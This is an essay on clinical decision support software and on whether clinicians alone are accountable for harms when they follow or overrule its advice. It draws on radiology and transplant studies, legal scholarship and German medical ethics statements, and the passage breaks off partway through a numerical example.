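# Clinical decision support as a tool, and whether the clinician alone can be accountable for its use

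## What clinical decision support is and what it means to be accountable

A clinical decision support system is software that takes data about a particular patient and gives the clinician a diagnosis, a prediction or a recommendation. Researchers built the first such systems in the 1970s, and according to the review *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, people were already asking then who would be at fault if a doctor followed a system whose recommendations nobody could fully explain. On the tool view, the clinician is accountable because the system is only an instrument and she is the one who deals with the patient. Critics reply that a fault in the system can leave her unable to judge its advice, and that it is then unfair to hold her accountable for the result, or at least to hold her alone accountable.

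These systems are common but far from universal. *Uptake of Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Professionals* (Exmann, Hiltunen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 people who care for older patients in seven countries. Of these, 78 reported using a system of some kind and 34 reported using one that makes predictions. The researchers chose their respondents by hand, at least 20 per country, so the figures are only a rough guide.

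### A radiologist and a flagged scan

A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The drug t-PA may help if the cause is a clot in the brain, but it can do severe damage if the cause is a bleed. The patient therefore has a CT scan of the head, and a radiologist checks it for blood. She sees none, although the decision support system has flagged the scan as abnormal. She stands by her own reading, and the patient receives t-PA. A bleed that she missed leaves him with irreversible brain damage, and he sues her.

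The case comes from *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an experiment with mock jurors, but similar cases occur in practice. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* compared radiology reports with an expert reading of the same scans and found one scan that the report wrongly called normal and the system correctly flagged. The system also missed 11 bleeds and raised 46 false alarms, about a third of them over harmless calcium deposits, so radiologists are often right to overrule a flag.

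### What goes in and what comes out

Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a study of Australian law, describes clinical decision support systems as comparing a patient's data with a body of knowledge to produce advice for that patient. They support a decision without dictating it or carrying it out. This description covers many kinds of software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, lists alerts, reminders, standard sets of orders and documentation templates alongside diagnostic support. American law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses a CT image is not exempt, however clearly it shows the basis for its recommendations.

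How a system produces its advice matters a good deal in deciding who should answer for an error. In the older and still more common kind of system, people write rules such as "if the patient has this condition and is not taking that drug, recommend the drug." The quality of the advice depends on the experts who supplied the rules and the engineers who coded them. Prictor describes a hypothetical failure that she adapted from an American case report. A drug database sorts certain blood pressure medicines into alpha blockers, beta blockers and medicines that do both. An engineer wrongly assumes that the medicines in the third group also appear in the first two lists. A patient who has had a heart attack is already taking one of these double-acting medicines, but the system finds no beta blocker on his record and recommends one. The clinician prescribes it, and the patient dies at home of an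 overdose three days later.

The mistake there is a false assumption in a particular piece of code, and anyone who reads the code alongside the database can find it. With a model trained on data, there may be no line of code that contains the mistake. The developer supplies past cases and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit them, so the advice can only be as good as the cases. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, retell the story of a model, never used on patients, that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other people. The arithmetic was correct. In the records, patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care when they had pneumonia, and they did well there. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would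 have sent home patients with asthma, whose low death rate depended on intensive care.

Software that reads head scans is of the trained kind. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three such products at a Stockholm hospital. The developers had trained all three on scans annotated by specialists. Each product produces a flag and an image that marks the suspicious area with a coloured overlay or an outline.

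That picture helps with only part of the problem of opacity, which is a user's inability to find out how or why a system reached a given output. Explaining how means identifying which features of the image counted in the calculation and how much weight each had. Explaining why means identifying what it is about the patient that makes the output correct, if it is correct. The radiologist can see where the system places the bleed, but not what the software used to distinguish that patch from the normal tissue beside it.

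How opaque a system is depends on what its user can find out about it at the time of use, which doesn't always match whether it runs on written rules or a trained model. Exmann and colleagues count the CHA2DS2-VASc score, a points scale for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat, among the data-driven systems, yet a doctor can add it up by hand. The beta blocker alert in Prictor's scenario runs on hand-written rules, but the developer tells clinicians nothing about where the rules came from or how they were tested, so to the prescriber it is effectively as opaque as a neural network.

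Systems also differ in how much they do without the clinician. A conventional system takes in patient data and gives the clinician a statement to consider. An integrative system requests and gathers data on its own, presents its result and writes it into the patient's record. A fully automated system reaches the decision without a clinician; a few exist for narrow tasks. The head CT software is conventional as long as it only returns a flag. If it also fetched the patient's earlier scans and entered "suspected haemorrhage" in the record before the radiologist had looked, it would be integrative, and if she disagreed, she would be contradicting an entry that her colleagues might already have read. The dispute over the tool view concerns conventional and integrative systems, since a fully automated one has no clinician at the point of decision to hold responsible.

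### Four things "responsible" can mean

People who argue about whether the radiologist is responsible often mean different things by "responsible". Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, separate causal, moral and legal responsibility, and treat accountability and liability as further distinct forms. The radiologist could bear some of these and not others.

A person is causally responsible for a harm if their actions helped bring it about. Her report led to the t-PA, which led to the damage. The emergency doctor who ordered the drug is also causally responsible, and so is whoever set the threshold at which the software raises a flag. As Smith and colleagues accept, a person can contribute to a harm without being morally accountable for it.

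Moral responsibility concerns whether the radiologist deserves blame. Being accountable is slightly different, and means that she has to explain and justify her decision and is open to blame or sanction if she made it wrongly. Few people would deny that she should have to account for overruling the flag, but whether she should be blamed depends on the explanation she can give. People often confuse the two ideas, and the tool view looks either obvious or outrageous depending on which one a reader has in mind.

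Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Bleher and Braun give the example of pet owners, who pay for damage their animals do even when they had no direct control over them. The person at fault may also not have to pay. Smith and colleagues note that a clinician's employer will usually pay a negligence claim on her behalf, but that a lawsuit still harms her professionally and personally. So even if the hospital's insurance pays, it may still be unfair to single her out.

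Responsibility can also concern either the future or the past. Smith and colleagues distinguish prospective responsibility, a duty to look after someone from now on, from retrospective responsibility, which is answering for what has already happened. The radiologist had prospective responsibility as soon as the scan reached her. Retrospective responsibility arises only after the harm, when someone measures her conduct against a standard. Professional regulation covers both, with codes of conduct that set out the duties and fitness-to-practise hearings that deal with breaches. Smith and colleagues point out that the developers of these systems have no comparable profession with a code or a register to be struck from.

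### The two conditions for blame

Smith and colleagues borrow a test from the ethicist Fuscaldo for when it is fair to blame someone for a bad result. The person must have been free to act otherwise, and the consequences must have been reasonably foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in her position could have foreseen them. Philosophers have long disagreed about what freedom is, but a rough idea of it is enough here.

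The radiologist seems to meet the first condition. Nobody forced her to call the scan clear, and she could have looked again or asked a colleague. At the hospital that Järlevi and colleagues studied, though, a second radiologist checked every scan only within a few days, which is too late for a patient who needs a decision about t-PA now. Smith and colleagues describe another kind of pressure. A national body endorses a system, the hospital buys it, the insurer expects doctors to use it and the patient asks for it. This limits a clinician's freedom to do without the system more than her freedom to disagree with it, and this radiologist went wrong by disagreeing. The pressure would matter much more if a clinician followed bad advice from a system she had no real chance to refuse.

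Foreseeability is harder, but the Stockholm figures help. The hospital's first readers, mostly radiologists in training, worked without the software. They called 3,729 of 3,902 scans clear, and 24 of those 3,729 contained a bleed, or about one in 155. The best of the three systems flagged 17 of the 24. It also raised 39 false alarms across all the scans, at most 21 of them on scans where the reader had also wrongly reported a bleed. So when the reader saw nothing and this system raised a flag, which is the case that matters to our radiologist, there was a bleed between 30 and 49 per cent of the time.

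On those numbers, a reasonable radiologist could foresee that overruling the flag might end in disaster. But one of the other two systems caught only 3 of the 24 missed bleeds and raised 94 false alarms, so when it flagged a scan the reader thought clear, it was right about 3 or 4 per cent of the time. Even that may be enough to warrant a second look when the next step is t-PA. But a radiologist who had got used to that system and dismissed the flag would have made a much more forgivable mistake, and she could know which kind of system she was using only if someone had told her or had tested it locally.

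This reasoning has a gap, because the figures describe readers who had not seen any flag, whereas she had seen one and could have gone back to the image. Readers who take a careful second look should catch some of the missed bleeds and dismiss many of the false alarms. Järlevi and colleagues did not measure how many, and they leave the behaviour of radiologists working with the software to a later study. They report that the missed bleeds were mainly very small, shallow ones high on the surface of the brain. So it may have been foreseeable that the flag was right, but beyond her ability to confirm it from the image. In that case her fault, if any, was not getting help.

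If she defers to every flag, some patients with clots will go without a drug they need, and that harm is foreseeable too. She could foresee harm whichever way she decided, so that alone can't be enough to find her at fault. She needed some way to tell whether the flag on this particular scan was true or false.

### Accountable, or solely accountable

If the radiologist meets both conditions in full, she is accountable and blaming her would be fair. It does not follow that she alone is accountable. Sole accountability also means that the developer, the hospital and everyone else involved have nothing to answer for, which needs its own argument because the two conditions apply to each party separately. Two people can also both be fully to blame for the same harm, so more blame for one does not have to mean less for the other.

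The distinction is also a problem for critics of the tool view. Smith and colleagues object to making the clinician "wholly and solely" responsible. They want the developer to share the responsibility, but say explicitly that this does not relieve the clinician of hers. Even if such an argument succeeds completely, it does not refute the more modest claim that she is accountable. To refute that, a critic would have to show that she should not be accountable at all, which is much harder to believe of someone who looked at the scan and signed the report.

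Another detail from Stockholm shows how both parties could be at fault. The weakest of the three systems repeatedly mistook the falx, a fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain, for blood. The falx and the veins beside it accounted for 85 of the 110 structures the system wrongly marked. Suppose the developer knew this and kept quiet, and a radiologist, after months of false alarms along the falx, stopped looking closely at flags there and dismissed a real bleed. She could have looked, and she knew what a missed bleed can do. The developer could have issued a warning and foreseen how months of false alarms would affect the people reading the scans.

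## The case that the system is a tool and the clinician answers for it

The tool view treats a decision support system much as medicine treats a stethoscope. The doctor listens through the instrument, decides what she has heard and answers for the diagnosis. Set out as an argument, the view has three premises:

1. A system has no duties and cannot answer for anything.
2. A person who chooses to use an instrument, and acts on what it produces, answers for the act.
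3. The clinician examines the patient, learns things that nobody entered into the system, owes the patient a duty of care and can reject the advice.

It follows that she stays accountable for the decision, whatever the system recommended.

Few people dispute that a system cannot answer for anything. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), a paper on medical ethics, defends this claim using the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino's conditions for a moral agent: it must understand moral norms, act consciously and take responsibility. AI systems meet none of these conditions, so the clinician cannot hand her accountability over to one. Whether a machine could ever be conscious is disputed, but the tool view doesn't depend on the answer, because no court or medical board can discipline a program. Switching a program off might protect later patients, but it would not make anyone answer for the harm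 already done.

One early writer, Snapper (2009), disagreed in *Responsibility for computer-based decisions in health care*, a chapter for a collection that the ethicist Kenneth Goodman edited in the late 1990s. He treats the computer as an agent that can be responsible for certain kinds of error, and argues that giving computers some of the responsibility and duty would secure the social benefits of their wider use. His argument supports a useful convention, much like treating a company as a person in law. But a program, unlike a company, has no money or directors, so some person or organisation would still have to answer for its errors. In practice the proposal would move responsibility from the clinician to other people.

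In ordinary practice, a doctor who follows a colleague's mistaken advice can't simply pass the patient's complaint on to the colleague. In their textbook chapter *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*, Goodman, Cushman and the physician Randolph Miller (2014) expected American courts to let a patient sue a doctor who relied on an imperfect program, just as a patient can sue one who relied on an imperfect human consultant.

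Clinicians may not choose very freely whether to use the system, though, because they could be sued for leaving it off. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989), in *Computers in medicine*, warned physicians that they might be liable for failing to use a technology, even one that was not yet widespread, if they had access to it and it reduced the risk to the patient. The premise that the clinician chooses is therefore stronger if it refers to choosing what to do with the output.

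"Answers for" can also be wrongly taken to mean "is to blame for." A user who lacked control, or could not have foreseen the harm, is not to blame for it, although *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) makes an exception where recklessness caused the loss of control or negligence caused the ignorance. If a scalpel blade snaps because of a flaw in the steel that no surgeon could have seen, the surgeon has to explain what happened, but she isn't to blame. So the user of an instrument is always accountable for its use but not always to blame. Read that way, the premise is true, but it is weaker than many people think.

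Goodman and Cushman advise against using a diagnostic system in any setting where a knowledgeable clinician cannot immediately override it. They add that clinicians must train on the system, understand its limits and not give up their own judgement by reflex. On the tool view, a hospital therefore has obligations before anything goes wrong. If the workflow leaves clinicians no time to disagree with the system, the hospital can't point to their power to disagree when a patient is harmed.

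### What direct contact adds

The view appeals largely because people picture a doctor with a patient in front of her. In a 1936 passage quoted at the head of Goodman and Cushman's chapter, the surgeon William Arbuthnot-Lane accepted that doctors increasingly relied on mechanical aids to diagnosis, but insisted that the doctor's five senses must always play the larger part.

Some of what the doctor learns at the bedside is clinical. Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing works without the doctor*, interviewed 14 physicians who care for kidney transplant patients. Most stressed the importance of seeing the patient directly, saying that the first impression strongly influences later treatment and that a doctor should not form an opinion from laboratory results alone. One pointed out that patients tell nurses things they have not told the doctor, and that nurses notice things the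 doctor has missed. Bedside knowledge is therefore spread across the team, and the doctor has to ask the others for what she has not learned herself.

Contact with the patient also shows the clinician what the patient wants. *The Doctor Is Still the Boss in the AI Era* (Tomlin, 2023) gives an example from Virginia Bartlett, an ethicist at the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles. If a cancer drug has a 15 per cent chance of working, one patient may think that worth the side effects and another may not, and the calculation that produced the figure has no bearing on which of them is right.

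*Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Schneider, Liedtke and colleagues, 2025), which draws on focus groups with German patients, reports a sharper case from a patient on a home ventilator. A system might warn that someone is getting far too much air when that person knows this and wants the extra air because it makes speaking easier. The warning would be correct, but the carer may still be right to ignore it. The patient called this a right to medical irrationality, although preferring speech to an ideal air setting seems rational. A carer who read only the warning would not know that there was a choice to make.

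Patients also need somebody to turn to. Goodman and Cushman recall that many jurisdictions required counselling before and after an HIV test, because good care includes explaining what a result means and offering comfort and hope where possible. The transplant physicians likewise thought that they still had to explain a system's results when they used one, and that giving a patient bare figures would seem untrustworthy. If the treatment goes badly, the patient will want an explanation from the person who explained the results.

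It is less clear how much of this bears on accountability. *The wizard behind the curtain*, a paper on whether programmers are in effect providers of care, uses the example of the medical tricorder from *Star Trek*, a hand-held device without which the ship's doctor can diagnose almost nothing. According to the paper, the device does what a consultant does, except that the consultant is usually at the bedside and the programmer who wrote down the reasoning is elsewhere. Absence from the bedside does not seem enough to remove accountability, since few people would say that a specialist who gives advice over the telephone, without ever having seen the patient, has nothing to answer for.

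The radiologist is in much the same position. She may never meet the man whose scan she reads, and most of what she knows about his brain comes from the image that the software has also analysed, though she also has the request form and a telephone. She is accountable because she has a duty to the patient and the power to disagree with the software's flag. Contact with the patient can't be the source of her accountability, because she would then be less accountable than the emergency doctor for a mistake in her own report. Direct contact does let the emergency doctor find out when the symptoms began and what other drugs the man takes, which can provide more grounds for disagreeing with the flag.

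Contact with the patient also helps with some faults in the advice much more than others. A doctor can learn from talking to the patient that a 15 per cent chance isn't worth the side effects, but not whether the true figure is 15 per cent or 5.

### From expert systems to professional bodies

The tool view developed alongside the first medical expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules and facts supplied by specialists. Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, asked when doctors should use such programs, who should use them and what legal status a program has when it gives medical advice, but found few definitive answers.

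In 1990 Miller, who also worked on the 2014 textbook chapter, set out what he called the "standard view". As Goodman and Cushman summarise it, human thinking suits the complex task of diagnosis better than machine intelligence does, so the clinician's judgement should take precedence over even an exemplary system. On this view, the systems support decisions rather than make them, and should be judged by whether clinicians perform better with them than they do without them.

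The case for putting the clinician in charge mixes the claim that she is better at the job with a different reason, that the state licenses her and she knows the patient. The first is a factual claim that could become false, and the textbook chapter itself says that people must keep testing it. It was already doubtful for the narrow task of reading head scans in Stockholm, where the best product detected most of the bleeds that the first readers had missed. The argument from the three premises doesn't depend on the clinician being better. She can be accountable for a decision that a machine would get right more often than she would, just as a family doctor is accountable for acting on a cardiologist's letter. But the more often the machine is right, the harder it is to say when she should have rejected its advice.

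The word "tool" has also been used for reasons that had little to do with blame. Liu, Wyatt and Altman (2006), in *Decision tools in health care*, proposed "decision tool" as a general name for computer systems, paper charts, reminders and any other aid that uses a patient's data and some built-in knowledge to advise on that patient's care. They thought too many developers were in love with the technology, and they wanted all these aids to be evaluated in the same way, ideally with randomised trials like those for drugs. By their definition, the software that flags the scan is a decision tool, but the CT scanner is not, because it supplies data without interpreting them. Unlike a scalpel or a stethoscope, a decision tool contains someone else's opinion about what the data mean.

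Developers have taken up the same language. IBM's Watson for Oncology analyzed a cancer patient's record and gave the doctor a ranked list of treatments. Smith and colleagues quote an IBM consultant who said that Watson "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do" and only makes recommendations. This is accurate, but it is also convenient for the seller, because it leaves the doctor to answer for the outcome whether or not she follows the list. The fact that the doctor decides doesn't settle who is responsible for the quality of the list.

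In *Bridging perspectives* (2026), an interview study of AI experts and health professionals, most of the AI experts said that clinicians hold the final responsibility, as the regulations provide. Some added that this depends on the experts defining what the system is for and training people to use it properly. If they leave that unclear, responsibility may shift back to the developer. Most of the health professionals also wanted to keep the final say, partly because they did not yet trust the systems enough to give it up.

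Medical associations have generally presented this responsibility as a professional duty. In June 2021 the German Medical Association's Central Ethics Commission adopted a statement on decision support in medical practice, *Entscheidungsunterstützung ärztlicher Tätigkeit durch Künstliche Intelligenz*. It describes the systems as a way to give doctor and patient large amounts of clinical information for a decision they make together. When the statement was published, the association's president, Klaus Reinhardt, said that doctors would have to check whether a system's diagnostic suggestions were plausible, according to the Ärztekammer Saarland, a regional medical chamber.

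*Clinical Decision Support Systems at the Intersection of Technology and Ethics* (Ziethmann, Elia and colleagues, 2025) lists the responsibilities that the Commission's statement assigns to each group. Doctors are responsible for their own digital skills, for knowing the systems' problems, for checking that recommendations are plausible, and for the entire process of diagnosis and treatment. Hospitals have to decide which systems to introduce and train their staff to use them. Legislators should review medical device law, and medical societies should take the systems into account in their guidelines.

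The Commission calls for the systems to be maintained and protected, for their use of data to be inspected and certified, for research on making them explainable and free of discrimination, and for digital skills to be taught in medical training. According to Ziethmann and colleagues, it does not specify who should do these things. They suggest, for example, that manufacturers should be responsible for maintenance. They also call the statement vague on accountability and object that it uses the single word "manufacturer" for everyone who collects the data, trains the model, builds the software around it and tests the result.

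I think the criticism is fair, and it is more serious because the bedside duties are all assigned but depend on several others that are not. A doctor can check that a recommendation is plausible, but an unmaintained system may keep producing plausible recommendations for some time. The Commission divides responsibility across three levels, which are doctors, institutions and the wider health system, so it does not ask doctors to account for every aspect of a system's use. Yet it also insists that nobody may delegate responsibility to a decision support system, and Ziethmann and colleagues take this to mean that doctors are legally responsible when treatment goes wrong.

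The statement is also inconsistent about what the systems are. In most places it describes them only as support, but one passage allows systems that replace medical decisions if the patient has given explicit consent. The tool view does not clearly apply to such systems, since the clinician would no longer be making the decision.

The German medical profession has kept to the main position since then. Dercks (2024), writing in the magazine of the Westphalia-Lippe medical chamber, reports that its president, Hans-Albert Gehle, said AI may support doctors but must not relieve them of decisions or responsibility, and that patients expect a personal relationship which AI cannot provide. The tone changes slightly in *Anforderungen an den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz im Gesundheitswesen aus ärztlicher Sicht*, a motion that the board of the Bundesärztekammer, the national association, put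 to the 129th German Medical Assembly. The board expects AI to support doctors in particular tasks and partly take those tasks over. If that happens, the description of the system as a mere adviser will fit some of its work less well.

### Doctors and patients on the system as an instrument

Samhammer and colleagues interviewed transplant physicians who had just tried a decision support system. The system was trained on the routine records of about 1,500 patients and estimated the risk that a patient would reject or lose the transplanted kidney in the next 90 days. Half of the physicians were senior and half junior. They made their predictions first without the system and then with it.

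All of the physicians held the treating physician responsible and did not expect the system to change that. They saw its prediction as one more piece of information to weigh. Some worried that if the physician did not take responsibility for a decision made with the system, nobody could be held accountable for it. Handing over responsibility would also mean losing authority. But the physicians also thought that a system could ease the burden of responsibility by providing an additional justification for the decision. This is a little hard to reconcile with their view that the system would not change who is responsible. If agreement with the system helps justify a decision, then the system's developer has contributed to the justification, and disagreement will presumably need more defending than before.

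The physicians used the system in different ways. One took an initial direction from it and then checked that against the records. Another made up her own mind before consulting it, because she was afraid of becoming "lazy in thinking". Some ignored predictions that seemed absurd to them. The physicians were free to reject the system's advice, as the tool view requires.

The physicians' predictions did not improve with the system, however. The researchers measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 means that every patient who later had the problem was given a higher risk than every patient who did not. For rejection, the physicians scored about 0.64 on their own and 0.63 with the system. For loss of the kidney, they scored 0.81 on their own and 0.78 with the system. The system itself had scored 0.83 and 0.95 respectively in its developers' internal tests. The study used recorded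 cases, which leave out whatever a physician would have learned by meeting the patient, so it isn't a fair trial of clinical judgement as a whole. Still, it bears on whether physicians can tell which advice to reject, whereas the interviews are evidence only that they are free to reject it.

The 18 patients in the study by Schneider and colleagues came to a similar view. They met by video in three groups, for about two hours each, between April 2021 and April 2022. One group discussed an app that helps kidney specialists with prognosis and treatment plans, another a system that guides a surgeon's incisions, and the third an alert system for people on ventilators at home. The researchers recruited the participants through self-help groups, so they were probably more interested in their own care than most patients are.

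The patients mainly saw the systems as instruments. One member of the surgery group said responsibility stays with "the one who is holding the knife in his hands". Another reasoned that the AI gives the surgeon suggestions, not instructions, so the surgeon makes the decision and is therefore responsible for it. In conversation, this patient had arrived at very nearly the argument from the three premises.

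Several participants went further and wanted the surgeon to have sole responsibility. They named manufacturers, programmers and hospitals as others who might be responsible, but they doubted that a patient could ever hold a company to account, because the company is hard to reach and the patient would have to prove that the device had gone wrong. This reason has almost nothing to do with fault. One participant wanted the question settled before any system came into use, so that no patient would have to pursue the producer for damages. The participants did accept that producers should answer for software errors, within limits.

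So the patients who asked for sole responsibility wanted somebody to go to. A rule that the hospital must compensate the patient first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault would give them most of that without treating the surgeon as the only person at fault. Participants also doubted their own preference. One questioned whether clinicians would accept responsibility at such risk to themselves, and another thought economic pressure within hospitals would make it hard for clinicians to refuse the technology. A member of the kidney group said she would never hand over work based on something she could not understand, and wanted the doctor to know what data the app had used.

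Some participants slipped from thinking of the system as a tool into thinking of it as a second opinion, and one said she would be "completely lost" if it disagreed with her doctor. The doctor's power to reject the advice is less clearly reassuring to a patient who thinks this way, because the doctor may be the one who is wrong.

These studies show that the tool view matches what many doctors and patients expect of each other. But they are small and cover people with particular illnesses or jobs, and agreement among those people can't show that the view is correct. When doctors say they will answer for their decisions and patients rely on that, they give each other a reason to keep to the arrangement. Neither group promised that manufacturers would bear no responsibility.

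### Whether she alone is accountable

The three premises show that the clinician is accountable, but not that she alone is. The argument would single her out only if she and the system were the only candidates. The system is ruled out because it cannot answer for itself, but the people who designed, tested, sold and installed it could also be accountable.

Tomlin's article is a good example of how easily the two conclusions are confused. According to a line under the headline, clinicians should always keep liability for their tools. But Bartlett, whose remarks appear in the article, starts from the same premise as the tool view, that AI is a tool and not an entity in its own right, and concludes that the people who make it and the people who use it are both responsible.

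People who use ordinary instruments answer for how they use them, and manufacturers answer for defects. A surgeon answers for cutting in the wrong place, but the manufacturer answers if the blade snaps because the steel was bad. Likewise, a doctor answers for choosing a drug and its dose, and the company that makes the drug answers for a contaminated batch. American law is particularly strict about such defects. Goodman and Cushman explain that a manufacturer can be liable to an injured buyer even if its design and production were exemplary and only one item in ten million was defective, provided that the defect made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury. If a decision support system is an instrument like these, its developer should answer for its defects too, and should not be able to avoid that responsibility by calling the product a tool.

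A defender of sole accountability might cite the "learned intermediary" rule from prescription drug cases, under which a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes for them. Liu and colleagues say that a system should treat its user as a learned intermediary. But the rule has never excused a company for selling contaminated pills, and a doctor has to receive an adequate warning before she can pass it on or act on it. Liu and colleagues contrast the learned intermediary with a black box for much the same reason, since a user who learns nothing from the system about its advice cannot mediate.

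Defects are harder to identify in software than in drugs or scalpels. A broken blade is obvious, but a head scan product that misses a bleed may be working exactly as its developer intended, because every such product misses some. Drugs are a closer parallel than blades. Doctors agree to manage the known side effects listed on a drug's label, but the company is at fault for any it concealed. Goodman and Cushman suggest that proper labelling could benefit both the makers and the users of expert systems. If a developer publishes its product's miss rate and the kinds of bleed it tends to miss, more of the responsibility for an ordinary miss falls on the radiologist. If the developer withholds those figures, it can't reasonably blame her for failing to allow for them.

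The law is also uncertain. Goodman and Cushman expected American courts to treat programs sold to clinicians as services, so a patient would have to prove negligence and could not rely on strict liability, which applies to products. They were unsure whether a patient could successfully sue the developer, because the licensed practitioner has to uphold the standard of care. They also thought courts might struggle to tell improper use of a sound system from proper use of a flawed one. A developer might escape liability for these reasons and could still be to blame.

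The tool view needs another premise to get from "the clinician is accountable" to "only the clinician is accountable". One candidate is that she can detect the tool's faults. Smith and colleagues describe an argument that relies on this premise, then reject the argument. It holds that many people and machines may contribute to a decision, but the clinician in charge has the job of finding the errors in their contributions. If she acts on bad advice, she has failed at that job and is responsible. Smith and colleagues point out that this assumes she can spot the errors, and critics of the tool view object most strongly to that assumption.

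Even if the clinician could spot every error the system made, she would not be the only person at fault. In the beta blocker case, the patient's record already listed a medicine that slows the heart, and a prescriber who recognised it could have caught the mistake. The engineer's assumption about the drug lists would still have been wrong and put the patient in danger. The clinician is solely accountable only if all responsibility for a harm falls on the last person who could have prevented it. Medicine does not follow that principle elsewhere. A pharmacist who fails to notice a tenfold overdose has made a serious mistake, and so has the doctor who prescribed it.

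The other possible justification is that patients are safest when a single person has to answer. This is an argument about consequences, so it could succeed even if other people were equally to blame. It might work because a clinician who knows that nobody else will answer takes more care, or because an injured patient knows where to go. The German patients had the second reason in mind, and a hospital could meet that need at least as well as a surgeon could. The first reason is a prediction about behaviour that could be wrong. A radiologist who fears being the only one blamed may look at a flagged scan twice, or she may decide it is safest for her to agree with every flag.

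## The objection that the clinician cannot evaluate the advice

The argument for sole accountability assumes that the clinician can find the faults in a system's advice, but some kinds of fault are much harder to find than others. Looking at a flagged scan a second time, for example, helps only if the scan shows something she can see.

### What can go wrong, and how much of it she can see

Opacity makes every other fault harder to find. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity. A company may keep its methods secret, the user may lack the technical knowledge to understand them, or the algorithm may be too large and complex for anyone to follow. Disclosure would remove the secrecy and training might supply the missing knowledge, but neither would help with the complexity, because even the people who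 built such a system could not pause it partway through a calculation and say what it had done so far or would do next.

The training data may also contain few people like her patient. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay by two medical ethicists at Tübingen, points out that people and measurements missing from the data do not exist for the system. A skin-lesion program trained almost entirely on photographs of pale skin will still give an answer for a patient with dark skin, and the answer will look like any other. The doctor can compare her patient's skin with the training photographs only if the developer has published what they show.

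A clinician has a better chance of spotting bad advice when the inputs are missing, out of date or misleading. If a system works out a dose from a kidney test done in March, and the patient has become much sicker since, a clinician who sees the date can discount the advice. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) presents a harder hypothetical case. A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department tired, unwell and slightly confused. A triage system rates her at low risk from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so the staff attend to other patients first. Some hours later she goes into septic shock. The system relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis, but she had been taking a beta blocker, which slows the heart. Her recorded pulse was accurate, but it was not reassuring in someone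 on that drug. A clinician who knew about the drug could have worked this out without seeing inside the model.

An update can change the advice even when the patient hasn't changed. Smith and colleagues worry that systems that keep learning in use could recommend one treatment today and another tomorrow for the same person. A product that changes only when the developer releases a new version is easier to keep track of, as long as someone tells clinicians about the change. Otherwise a doctor's experience with the old version can mislead her about the new one.

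Systems that generate text raise a different problem because a false sentence can read just as well as a true one. If a summary of a patient's notes says "no known allergies", the doctor can check the notes, although that uses up some of the time the summary was meant to save. Omissions are worse, because if the summary leaves out an allergy, the doctor has no statement to doubt. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* warns that what a summary leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

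### The dilemma

Smith and colleagues argue that the difficulty would remain even if developers fixed many of these faults. A hospital buys a system because it can produce conclusions that a clinician could not reach by herself. When its advice conflicts with her judgment, the advice may be wrong, or it may reflect something she missed. The patient suffers if she follows wrong advice or overrides correct advice. As the system improves, her disagreement becomes weaker evidence that it has made an error.

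When a clinician disagrees with a colleague, she can ask him what he saw and why it worried him, but she cannot question an opaque system like this. Smith and colleagues think the problem also arises, perhaps less severely, when such a system gives a probability and no recommendation, because she still cannot check the calculation. They welcome training for clinicians but do not expect it to remove the uncertainty about a particular output.

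Rejecting a system's recommendation can also take more work than accepting it. According to *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, someone who rejects a recommendation often has to produce more and better evidence than went into making it. If the system contradicts a clinical guideline and the doctor can't resolve the conflict, she may have no better option than to present both recommendations and let the patient choose. This respects the patient's right to decide, but the patient is even less likely to be able to resolve the conflict.

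The dilemma is real, but Smith and colleagues make it too general by treating findings that are hard to spot as if they were also hard to check. A radiologist might miss a faint patch on a scan but recognise it as blood once the software outlines it. She might also see that the outlined patch is a calcium deposit. Hospitals also buy software because it is fast, or because a tired reader benefits from a second check, and neither reason requires the software to be better than she is.

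The argument applies much better to two kinds of output. One is a prediction, such as the risk that a patient will lose a transplanted kidney within 90 days, because nothing in the patient today shows whether the figure is right. The other is a missing alert. When the software fails to flag a bleed, the radiologist has no outline to examine, only the reading she would have made without the software.

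Medicine seems to face an unattractive choice with systems like these. Clinicians could refuse to use any tool whose advice they cannot judge, but patients would then lose any benefit from those tools. A hospital that rejected the best of the Stockholm products for being opaque, for example, would go on missing bleeds that the software could have caught. Alternatively, clinicians could use the tools, and everyone else would have to reconsider who is accountable for the errors.

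### A disagreement in numbers

A clinician who cannot see inside a system may still be able to work out how much to trust its advice. Suppose that 10 per cent of a clinic's patients have a certain disease. The system gives a positive result for 95 per cent of the patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). The clinician's sensitivity is 80 per cent and her specificity is also 90 per cent. Suppose too that their errors are independent given the patient's true state. Among patients who have the disease, for instance, she is no more likely to miss one that the system misses than one that it catches.

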